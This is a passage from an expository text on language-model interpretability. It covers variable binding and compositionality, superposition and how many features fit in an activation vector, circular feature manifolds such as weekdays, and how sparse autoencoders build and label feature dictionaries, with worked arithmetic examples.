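| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 90% | 98% |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 78% | 78% |

Most of the errors seem to come from recognising words rather than binding them. In the Spanish stories, the probe for names found exactly the right ones in 92% of passages, compared with 88% for countries, 74% for occupations and 58% for foods. If these errors were independent, all four probes would be right in 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.74 × 0.58 ≈ 35% of passages, so even perfect binding would raise the score only from 26% to about 35%. For the English stories, the same calculation gives 68%, compared with the 55% observed.

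When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with 50 random directions, the overlap on simple passages fell from 99% to 33%. Attaching all six attributes to one person would give the same score, because three of the six predicted propositions would be right, and the predicted and true sets would share three of nine distinct propositions. We can't determine who lives where from the concept probes alone.

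The probes were sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers. When the passage began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers gave all six correct propositions for only 7% of the simple passages, while the probes gave them for 98%. When the model had been trained to answer questions about Spanish passages wrongly, the overlap was zero for its answers but 68% for the probes. The model evidently still linked people to the right countries in cases where its output suggested otherwise.

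The probes are also seriously limited in what they can read. They never detect the relation. They output "lives in" whenever they find a country, because that is the only relation to countries in the closed world, so they would give the same output for "Greg hates Italy". They also can't represent Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", because they match names only with countries, foods and occupations, not with other names. Feng and colleagues say that future probes would need to cover the binding of fillers to roles, which they trace to Smolensky.

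### Twenty vectors and ten billion scenes

We can work out how much a network saves by binding. Take 10 names and 10 countries. A network needs 20 concept vectors for them, together with one mechanism for binding. Any name can go with any country, so the number of propositions about where someone lives is

10 × 10 = 100

A complete scene gives a country for every person. The first person can live in any of 10 countries, and so can each of the others:

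10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10^10 complete scenes

A network would need 100 units to have a separate one for each proposition, which is not much worse than the binding network's 20 vectors, but it would need ten billion to have a separate one for each scene. If an eleventh country were added, the binding network would need one more vector and could then represent 10 more propositions and 11^10 − 10^10 ≈ 15.9 billion more scenes.

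A vector has enough bits for this. Picking out one scene among 10^10 takes log₂ 10^10 ≈ 33.2 bits, and a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536. Keeping ten pairs apart is harder, because it requires ten marks that the model can distinguish.

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar example by the philosopher Gareth Evans. His toy language has 10 names and 10 predicates, such as "is asleep", and therefore 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and how to combine them, while another knows the 100 sentences separately by heart. Both understand the same sentences, so some philosophers doubted that any test could tell the speakers apart. Evans replied that we could look for structure in their internal states, or teach both a sentence with a new name, such as "Zoe is asleep". A speaker who combines words should then also understand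 "Zoe is tall". The binding experiments apply Evans's first test to networks' internal states, and other researchers have tested how networks handle new combinations.

### Longer lists and moving objects

Two or three pairs are far fewer than ten, and the simple account of binding breaks down as the list gets longer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. They wanted to know what a model has in its last vector just before it looks up the answer. An example with countries shows how they found out:

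| Text | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Greg, Italy | Laura, Peru | John, Japan | Mary, Kenya | Where does Mary live? |
| B | Laura, Italy | Greg, Japan | John, Peru | Mary, Kenya | Where does Greg live? |

The researchers ran the model on text B and copied its last vector into the run on text A. If the vector means "the second pair", the model will answer "Peru", because Peru is in the second pair of text A. If it means "the pair with Greg", the model will answer "Italy". If it already points to the word "Japan", the model will answer "Japan".

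All three happened. For the first and last groups of a long list, position almost entirely determined the answer. In the middle of a list of 20, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position, which suggests that the model's information about position was imprecise there. The name in the question and the direct pointer compensated for this imprecision. The problem was easy to miss in earlier experiments that used lists of two or three pairs, because nearly every pair in such a list is at one end.

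The model sometimes needs the pointer, even though it seems redundant, because attention only draws on the current and earlier positions. In "Greg lives in Italy", the vector at "Greg" can't include information from "Italy", which comes later. To answer "Who lives in Italy?", the model therefore can't search for a name with Italy attached to it. It has to identify the right name first and then attend to that name directly.

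Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula, with a blurred peak around the right position and sharp peaks for the name and the pointer. For one of the smaller models, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than assuming that every group is equally likely. The combined formula still worked well when the researchers put small amounts of filler text between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the name signal also weakened.

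Facts can also change during a text. If Greg moves from Italy to Peru, a model that only links his name to a country has two links and must distinguish the current one from the old one. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines passages in which objects are moved into and out of seven numbered boxes. It trained probes to identify which of 100 objects were in each box, and found that in Llama-3.1-70B the vector at the final token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes.

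The failed probes suggest that the model doesn't keep an up-to-date record of the facts in one place where a simple probe could read it, but given the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, they don't prove that the information is missing from the vector. The model may leave the facts scattered over the text and combine the ones it needs when asked a question. If so, a model can represent any of the 100 propositions in our example and answer correctly about any of the 10^10 scenes without ever having a single vector that represents a whole scene.

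### Teaching a network a new word

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni carried out the best-known test of new combinations, called SCAN, in 2018. Networks had to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. They did well when the test commands resembled those in training. But networks that had seen "jump" only on its own nearly always failed on "jump twice", even though they had seen many other verbs with "twice". This is Evans's test, and the networks behaved like the speaker who had learned whole sentences by heart.

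In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a transformer could pass such tests if it had practised learning new languages. In the set-up Woydt and colleagues describe, each training episode has its own small language, which translates eight made-up words into sequences of six colours. One word may stand for red and another may mean "repeat three times". The network receives some translated examples and has to translate new phrases without seeing the rules. The next episode uses a different language, so memorising one set of translations doesn't help. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. Lake and Baroni claimed that their network generalised as well as people or better, and they presented it as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

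Woydt and colleagues disagree, pointing out that the test languages were less new than they seemed. If we ignore which made-up word has which meaning, 179 of the 200 contained a combination of rules that had already occurred in the 100,000 training episodes. The network could have memorised these combinations and used the examples only to work out which word was which.

They also ran the trained network again on the test episodes and found three in which it translated only 41%, 52% and 54% of the new phrases correctly. In the worst of these, "fep" meant "twice" and "gazzer" meant "three times". The only example with "fep" was a phrase of the form "red gazzer fep", which translated as six reds. The other examples showed that "gazzer" triples, so the only sensible meaning for "fep" was "twice". The network nevertheless tended to treat "fep" as another word for "three times", which would have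 made the example translate as nine reds.

These were the worst of 200 episodes, so the percentages are not typical of the network. People make mistakes on such tasks too, and anyone who excuses human errors as failures of performance should consider the same excuse for a network. But an error in another episode is hard to excuse this way. The network usually grouped the words of a certain pattern in the same, unintended way, but for some choices of colour words its answers no longer fitted that grouping. The phrases had the same length and structure, so they should have been equally hard. This is like understanding "John loves Mary" but becoming unsure of the grammar when the sentence is about Greg and Laura.

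Woydt and colleagues conclude that neural networks in general have not yet learned systematic composition, but their experiments support a narrower conclusion because they tested one network that had learned only artificial colour languages. They add that this network recombines rules it has already learned but doesn't discover new ones, and that the approach is hard to extend to more deeply nested phrases.

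Russin and colleagues are more optimistic about language models. They review evidence that training on large amounts of text is a kind of meta-learning and can give a model similar abilities. This is plausible because every document introduces its own people, facts and sometimes terms, and a model that picks them up from the first few pages will predict the rest better. Size also seems to help. Feng and Steinhardt found binding marks in every sufficiently large model of the two families they tested, and swapping the marks had a more reliable effect in larger models. But for one question-answering task, they found that the model used a different mechanism, so even a large model doesn't always use the same marks.

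### Recombination and unbounded competence

Language models don't fit neatly into either side of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, which assumed that a network either has no combinatorial structure or merely implements a system of symbols. The models have reusable parts, since one mark can tie any of many names to any of many countries, and researchers can swap the parts with predictable results. But the models retrieve what belongs together in several overlapping ways rather than by a single rule, and at least one of those ways becomes less precise as the list gets longer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' formula predicts the errors in the middle of the list, which a purely classical description would leave out.

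The experiments also provide some of the evidence that Woydt and colleagues ask for. Nobody designed the binding marks, and similar mechanisms appeared in several families of models after ordinary training. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the models got their structure from their training text. People wrote that text, and people who write about John loving Mary also write about Mary loving John. A network trained on a language without this regularity might not be systematic, so being a network still wouldn't explain why thinkers are systematic. This objection matters more for psychology than for counting what a particular trained model represents.

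The argument from composition therefore applies to neural networks within limits. A model can represent some new combinations of familiar parts, and the evidence for this is strongest for short lists of simple facts.

The claim of unbounded competence is harder to support for a network than for a person. When someone loses track of John's descendants, we can suppose that she knows a rule without a limit and that her memory failed. A language model finds the answer partly by using a position signal, and that signal blurs. If we leave out the blurring, we no longer describe the mechanism the model has. Filler text also weakened the sharper signal from the name in the question, which may look more like a rule that works at any length.

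Most of the experiments also use flat lists. Adding another person to a list only makes it longer, whereas "John's daughter's daughter" requires putting one thought inside another. Written notes let a transformer take more steps than its layers alone allow, so they could help it follow the series further, as paper helps a person. To find out whether a model has learned a general rule for the series, researchers would have to examine how it represents each descendant and whether it reuses the same operation at each step.

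## How many features fit in one activation vector

A network that builds propositions from parts needs far fewer parts than propositions, but a language model still needs parts for many people, places and topics. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that large models have information about little-known people, and presumably about more of them than the models have neurons. How can a vector of, say, 4,096 numbers represent so many features?

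### Features as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and an activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes this as

*f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*)

where *x* is a text, *f*(*x*) is the activation vector, the columns of *A* are the directions and *z*(*x*) lists the strengths. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one text, which researchers call sparsity.

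Suppose a vector has two numbers, and the direction for Italy is (1, 0) and the one for food is (0, 1). A text with strength 2 for Italy and 3 for food has the vector (2, 3). Multiplying this vector by each direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives back 2 and 3. This works because the directions are at right angles. A vector of *d* numbers has room for only *d* directions that are all at right angles to each other, so a third direction here must overlap with at least one of the first two. If we give weather the direction (0.6, 0.8), a text with strength 1 for weather alone will produce readings of 0.6 for Italy and 0.8 for food. Researchers call these false readings interference.

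Elhage and colleagues find the hypothesis plausible because most of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying and adding, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step. They find it harder to say what a feature is. If any function of the input counts as a feature, ten yes-or-no properties give 2^(2^10) ≈ 10^308 features. If only properties that people understand count, we leave out any that a network uses but we don't understand. They prefer to count the properties that would reliably have a dedicated neuron in a large enough network, although they admit this is slightly circular.

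### Almost at right angles

A network can have more than *d* features if some interference between them is acceptable. If every direction has length 1, the overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

In a large space, random directions are nearly at right angles. The squared overlaps between any direction and the 4,096 axes add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. Their average is therefore 1/4,096, and a typical overlap is about 1/64, or 0.016. Much larger overlaps are very rare. By a standard result, the chance that two random directions in *d* dimensions have an overlap above *e* or below −*e* is at most

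2exp(−*de*²/2)

where exp(*x*) means 2.718 to the power of *x*. For *d* = 4,096 and *e* = 0.1, this is about 1 in 390 million.

If we choose *N* random directions, they form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is less than *N*²/2. The average number of pairs that overlap too much is therefore less than

*N*²/2 × 2exp(−*de*²/2) = *N*² × exp(−*de*²/2)

When *N* = exp(*de*²/4), the right-hand side is exactly 1. If the average number of bad pairs is below 1, at least one choice of *N* directions must have none. About exp(*de*²/4) directions therefore fit. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, this gives

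*e* = 0.1: exp(10.24) ≈ 28,000 directions

*e* = 0.2: exp(40.96) ≈ 6 × 10^17 directions

At *e* = 0.3 the number is about 10^40. At *e* = 0.05 the formula gives only 13, fewer than the 4,096 directions at right angles, because it gives a guaranteed minimum, not the maximum. Doubling the tolerated overlap from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the guaranteed number by about 22 trillion. The number of features that fit in a vector therefore depends on how much interference the network can tolerate.

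### Why few features can be active at once

Interference also grows with the number of active features. If a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions and a text activates 100 of them with strength 1, the reading for any other feature is the sum of 100 overlaps, each typically about 1/64 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. This sum is typically about √100 × 1/64 ≈ 0.16 in size. Active features therefore have readings of around 1 and inactive ones around 0, give or take 0.16.

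When 100 of a million features are active and we count a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5, an inactive feature is counted by mistake only if the interference exceeds 3.2 times its typical size. This happens about 0.07% of the time, which still produces about 690 false alarms, compared with the 100 features that are really there. If only 25 of the same million features are active, the typical interference falls to 0.08, and we would expect one false alarm in about 13,000 texts.

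### What small networks learn

The calculation shows that there is room for extra features, but not that training makes networks use it. Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 on networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input was a list of made-up features, each of which was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network was trained to compress the list into a shorter vector and then reconstruct it, with errors on important features penalized more heavily. The last step of the reconstruction was a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

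One network had to compress five features into two numbers. When the features were nearly always active, it represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The network thus showed superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions, once the features were sparse enough. A version without the ReLU never did. When it compressed 20 features into five numbers, it kept only the five most important, however sparse the features were.

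We can see why the ReLU matters by storing two features, *A* and *B*, in a single number:

*h* = *A* − *B*

We read *A* by applying the ReLU to *h*, and *B* by applying it to −*h*. If *A* is 1 and *B* is 0, then *h* is 1 and the readings are correctly 1 and 0. If both are 1, then *h* is 0 and both readings are wrong. Two independent features that are each active half the time are active together in 25% of inputs, but if each is active 1% of the time, they coincide in only 0.01%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, notes that as two such features become sparser, a ReLU recovers nearly all the variation in both. Any linear method misses at least half the variation in each.

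In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have an overlap of 0.31, so interference can be positive, and the ReLU alone doesn't remove it. The network learned to subtract a small amount from every reading before applying the ReLU.

In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features, doubling the length of the vector only doubled the number of features the network learned, whereas in the formula exp(*de*²/4), doubling *d* squares the number. The results differ because the formula covers only pairs of directions. In the experiment, each feature had its own chance of being active, so more features also meant more active features and more interference. If a model's features are each active in one text in 10,000, a million features give an average of 100 active ones per text, and two million give 200. The number of features can grow exponentially with *d* only if the number of active ones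 stays roughly the same.

Training settings can also change how many features a network represents in vectors of a given length. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used similar networks with 1,000 features and found that they represented frequent features better than rare ones. Varying the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, changed how much superposition there was.

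Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this generalises to real networks, and they are least confident about the pentagons and other shapes. They knew every feature in advance because they had made the data, whereas nobody knows every feature of a language model in advance. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, as we would expect from superposition. But Shi and colleagues point out that this also happens without superposition, when features at right angles to each other don't line up with the neurons.

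### The cost of reading features back

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, while linear access means we can read each feature by taking the dot product of that vector with a probe vector.

A probe can point in a different direction from the feature it reads, but it must be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for "happy", while (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Both features can be read perfectly even though their directions are far from perpendicular.

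Garg and colleagues ask how long a vector must be if linear probes are to work for every possible combination of *k* active features out of *m*. One solution is to keep each overlap below *ε*/*k*, where *ε* is the largest error we allow, so that *k* overlaps together can't exceed *ε*. Putting *ε*/*k* into our formula for nearly perpendicular directions gives

*d* = 4*k*² × ln(*m*) ÷ *ε*²

For a million features, ten of them active, and an error of at most 0.5, the vector needs 4 × 100 × 13.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 22,100 numbers. With 20 active features it needs about 88,400. With 100 it would need 2.2 million, which is more than the one million needed to give every feature its own number. Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions and linear probes avoids this roughly quadratic growth in *k*, the number of active features. Adding a ReLU to the probes doesn't help much. The length needs to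 grow only about in proportion to *k* if the features are read by searching for the simplest combination that would produce the whole vector, but a network layer can't easily carry out such a search.

These figures are much less favourable than our calculation with 25 active features, where 4,096 numbers were almost always enough. Our calculation was about typical texts and tolerated an occasional mistake, while Garg and colleagues require success even for the worst possible combination of features, which might never occur in a real text. Shi and colleagues observe that results in this field often seem to conflict only because they are based on different assumptions about how features are read, their patterns of activity or the errors permitted.

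Small changes in these assumptions can greatly change how many features fit. In *The Ball and the Box* (2026), the maximum number of features grows exponentially with *d*/*k*, and the choice of error criterion changes a constant that divides the exponent. If a different criterion doubles that constant, the maximum falls to its square root, for example from a million features to a thousand.

### Storing features and computing new ones

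A network also has to compute new features from those it has. For example, a layer might compute "Italian food" as the logical AND of "Italy" and "food", which is active only if both features are.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a limit on how many new features a network can compute, using an argument much like the pigeonhole principle. Suppose that we want to be able to set the weights of a layer so that it computes any list of ANDs we choose from a million features. There are about 5 × 10^11 pairs of features, so it takes 39 bits to specify one pair. The weights must contain the whole list, because nothing else in the layer depends on which list we chose. A layer of 4,096 neurons that each read 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million weights, or 268 million bits at 16 bits per weight:

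268 million ÷ 39 ≈ 6.9 million ANDs

If training can use only about 2 bits per weight, as Allen-Zhu and Li found for facts, the limit is about 860,000. In general, Adler and Shavit show that *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* new features. Doubling a layer's width therefore allows roughly four times as many computed features, but squares the number of nearly perpendicular directions. Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to their limit when only a few features are active at once.

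*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that seems to do better than this limit allows. The layer computes the AND of every pair of *m* features, using a number of neurons that grows roughly as *m*^(2/3). With 1,000 times as many features, it needs roughly 100 times as many neurons, while a layer with one neuron per pair would need a million times as many.

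In their design, each neuron takes input from a small random group of features and outputs 1 if at least two of them are active, and 0 otherwise. To find out whether "Italy" and "food" are both active, we average the outputs of the neurons that take input from both. Suppose there are 20 such neurons and one of them also takes input from "weather". If Italy and food are the only active features, all 20 neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If Italy and weather are active but food isn't, only that one neuron outputs 1, so the average is 0.05 instead of 0.

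The two results are compatible because "all pairs" is a single fixed task. The weights don't have to specify which pairs we want, so Adler and Shavit's counting argument doesn't apply. It applies when a network must learn a particular, irregular selection, such as which names go with which professions.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that we can approximately read off all the ANDs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. If a layer represents every feature it carries information about, an untrained layer would therefore represent an enormous number of features that no later layer uses. This is a strong reason to ask for evidence that the network uses a feature before cataloguing it.

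Errors build up if a network computes ANDs of ANDs over many layers. Hänni and colleagues show that, with extra layers to correct these errors, a network of width *d* can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about *d*^1.5. For *d* = 4,096 this is about 262,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, which could change the figure considerably. These designs are theoretical, but Adler and Shavit report that later experiments found one of their techniques in small networks after ordinary training. How close a large language model comes to the limit is unknown. But a direction that no layer writes to or reads from represents nothing, so most of the 6 × 10^17 nearly perpendicular directions must be unused.

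### A list of features is not a list of states

Even a complete list of features would not list the states a vector can be in, since a state involves many features at once. Suppose that a model has a million features and that exactly 100 are active. The number of possible sets is

(1,000,000 × 999,999 × … × 999,901) ÷ (100 × 99 × … × 1) ≈ 10^600 ÷ 10^158 = 10^442

This counts only which features are active. If each active feature can also have one of ten strengths, there are 10^100 ways to assign strengths within each set, and the total rises to 10^542. Adding one feature to the model adds one entry to the list but about 10^438 possible sets, even ignoring strengths.

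A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has about 10^19,728 settings, more than enough to give every set of features its own. Reading the sets back is harder. Identifying one of the 10^442 sets of 100 features takes about 1,468 bits. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) calculated how much information a simple linear method can retrieve from sums of random vectors. It found a maximum of about 0.5 bits per neuron, falling towards 0.3 as more items are added. For 4,096 neurons, that is about 1,200 to 2,000 bits, so a set of 100 features is close to the limit. This is consistent with the 690 false alarms we calculated, though the comparison is rough because a trained network's directions aren't random.

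Most of the 10^442 sets would never occur, because features depend on one another. A text is unlikely to be a recipe, a court judgment and a football report at the same time. A set that does occur may still leave out who lives where, unless some of its features mark which person goes with which place.

### Seven days in a circle

The discussion so far has assumed that each feature has a single direction, along which it can only be stronger or weaker. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues argue that some features need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from activations, and found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B the days of the week lie in order around one circle and the months of the year form another.

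A circle takes up two dimensions, but it isn't simply two features, because its two coordinates are not independent. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle and Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so a first coordinate of 0.62 means the day is Tuesday or Sunday. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can be separate features because they vary more or less independently. "Breed of dog" can be split into one feature per breed if each breed has its own direction, because only one is active at a time.

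A circle is useful for questions such as "What day is two days after Saturday?", because adding two days means moving two places around it, whatever the starting day. Engels and colleagues changed the activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that both models use their circles for such questions. The researchers still regard the circle as linear in a broader sense, since it lies in a flat plane and the activation vector is a sum of features. They replace the single directions in the superposition hypothesis with small spaces that are nearly at right angles to each other.

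Researchers have since found many such shapes, which they call feature manifolds. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model tracks the number of characters in a line to break it in the right place. The counts lie along a curve that ripples through several dimensions. This curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would take one dimension but leave little room between neighbouring counts, and a separate dimension for each count, which would take too many dimensions. According to *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025), different models arrange the same type of item in similar shapes, and a model can change the shape to suit the task.

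### One feature on a curve

A circle contains infinitely many points. If each stood for something different, a single feature would have infinitely many values, at least with exact real numbers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) provides some evidence that the points in between have meanings. In tasks such as those about colours and temperatures, moving activations gradually along such curves changed the models' outputs smoothly. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "early morning" moved a weekday's position on the circle slightly towards the previous day, which suggests that the circle also represents the time of day.

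Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for weekdays, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth curve through the average vectors for the seven days and moved activations along it in equal steps. When they did this in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The change was smoother when they intervened in a late layer. They attribute this to there being fewer layers left to push the vector towards a particular day.

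They then looked for anything the model might represent between two days. The time of day moved the vectors, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, the time of day moved the vectors by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Shifting a vector halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift along the direction for early and late, which lies outside the plane, changed it by one to two hours.

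Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the vectors mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved closer to the centre of the circle. In ordinary web text, each day's vectors were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which moved all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared movement, seven separate clusters remained.

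This is good evidence against a continuous circle of weekdays, but weaker evidence against continuous features in general. We should expect gaps between weekdays because there are only seven, whereas colours and temperatures vary continuously. Gupta and colleagues leave colour to future work, and acknowledge that their sensitivity test partly reflects the model's use of a separate token for each day.

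The number of features that represent the weekdays depends on what we count. Under Engels and colleagues' definition there is one, because the circle can't be split up and the model computes with it as a whole. There are two if we count dimensions, and seven if we count the days the model can distinguish, or more if we include degrees of certainty. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) similarly treats the whole number system as a higher-level concept and a particular number as a lower-level one.

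The number of usable values in a truly continuous feature depends on how precisely the network can distinguish them. If it can distinguish points on a circle that are 5 degrees apart, the circle has 72 usable values, and at 1 degree it has 360. A catalogue can cover all of them with one entry that describes the curve and how to read a position on it.

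## How researchers build a dictionary of features

Feng and colleagues could catalogue their closed world with 131 directions because they had decided beforehand what to look for. Nobody has a list of what to look for in a whole language model, and a guess can miss how the network divides things up. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recount in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that researchers studying the Othello network first looked for features such as "there is a black piece here", but the network turned out to represent whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is or to their opponent.

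In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) see no way to search or enumerate a network's internal states without first splitting them into parts that people can understand separately. Single neurons are poor candidates for these parts. In the small language model the team studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

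Bricken and colleagues trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find the parts that make up a language model's internal states. The entries in the SAE's dictionary are called latents. A latent may or may not match a feature that the language model uses.

### From an activation vector to a few latents

An SAE rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers build one in five steps:

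1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and collect the activation vectors from one place in the network, such as the middle layer.
2. An encoder gives every latent a score for each vector, by taking the dot product of the vector with that latent's own list of weights.
3. A sparsity rule keeps a few of the scores and sets the rest to zero.
4. A decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its remaining score and adds up the results.
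5. A training algorithm compares this reconstruction with the original vector and adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the difference.

The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed at OpenAI, the steps are

*z* = TopK(*W*(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

error = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

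*x* is the activation vector and *x̂* is its reconstruction. Each row of *W* contains the encoder's weights for one latent, and each column of *D* is that latent's direction. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores, so *z* is a long list in which almost every entry is zero. The vector *b* is a learned constant, and the error is the sum of the squared differences between *x* and *x̂*.

Suppose an SAE has three latents with the directions we used earlier: (1, 0) for Italy, (0, 1) for food and (0.6, 0.8) for weather. To keep things simple, the encoder uses the same numbers as weights, *b* is zero and *k* is 1. The vector (3.2, 3.9) gets these scores:

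Italy: 3.2 × 1 + 3.9 × 0 = 3.2

food: 3.2 × 0 + 3.9 × 1 = 3.9

weather: 3.2 × 0.6 + 3.9 × 0.8 = 5.04

TopK keeps only weather, and the decoder produces

5.04 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.024, 4.032)

error = (3.2 − 3.024)² + (3.9 − 4.032)² ≈ 0.048

The squared length of the original vector is 25.45, so the reconstruction misses about 0.2% of it. Training would turn the direction for weather slightly towards this vector, then make similar adjustments for billions of other vectors. Gao and colleagues trained on 40 billion tokens.

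Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues used an older sparsity rule. Their encoder applies a ReLU, which removes only negative scores, and training minimises the error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active latents:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃ + …)

(This assumes directions of length 1.) With *λ* = 0.1, we can compare two descriptions of our vector:

Italy 3.2 and food 3.9: 0 + 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71

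weather 5.04: 0.048 + 0.1 × 5.04 ≈ 0.55

The first description is exact, but the second has the lower total because it uses only one latent. With this penalty, lowering the strength of weather from 5.04 to 4.99 reduces the total a little further, even though it makes the reconstruction worse. SAEs trained this way therefore underestimate how active their latents are, an error researchers call shrinkage.

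TopK avoids shrinkage, but it keeps the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to describe. A third rule, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own threshold and sets any score below that threshold to zero. With thresholds of 4.5, it too would keep only weather in our example.

All three rules assume that a description with few active features is usually the right one. A text about Italian food could have produced exactly the vector (3.2, 3.9), and the SAE would still have activated its weather feature. Such mistakes are rare only if few features are active at once, which is also what allows a network to use superposition.

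A dictionary can also have a small reconstruction error and still be a poor one. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent, by giving each vector its own entry. Like Block's table of conversations, it would cover everything but have no reusable parts.

More powerful methods can find sparse descriptions that an SAE misses. Bricken and colleagues avoided these methods partly because they might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder works much like one of the model's own layers, so the model should also be able to extract the features that the SAE finds.

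### How a latent gets its meaning

Training produces directions, each of which is a list of numbers with no label. To find out what a direction stands for, researchers collect the passages of text in which it is most active. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, one direction is latent number 31,164,353, and nearly all of the passages collected for it mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

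People can't read all the passages that activate millions of latents, so a language model reads them and writes a short label for each latent. Researchers then need to check the labels. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude a label and new text, and had it predict how active the latent would be at each token. They compared 540 predictions per latent with the real activity. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of several latents, from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). The Golden Gate latent's strongest activations consistently fitted its label, but some weaker ones were on text about similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

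A latent can look more specific than it is when researchers examine only its strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues sampled activations across the whole range. One of their latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which the latent was strongly active and 25% of those on which it was barely active.

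A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent-like unit from earlier work that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored high because the test mostly checked whether the label covered the cases where the unit was active. Suppose a text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 50 of them in those two phrases. The label covers all 50 activations, so its recall is 100%, but it also covers 950 cases where the unit is inactive, so its precision is only 5%. The problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose latents tend to be more specific.

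Even a precisely labelled latent may cover only part of the model's representation of a concept. In several passages, the latent for Arabic script was inactive at the prefix "al-", and a different latent was active there. Templeton and colleagues found it hard to measure how often such gaps occur, because unbiased samples of text about a concept are difficult to collect. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the Golden Gate latent was the most active in each.

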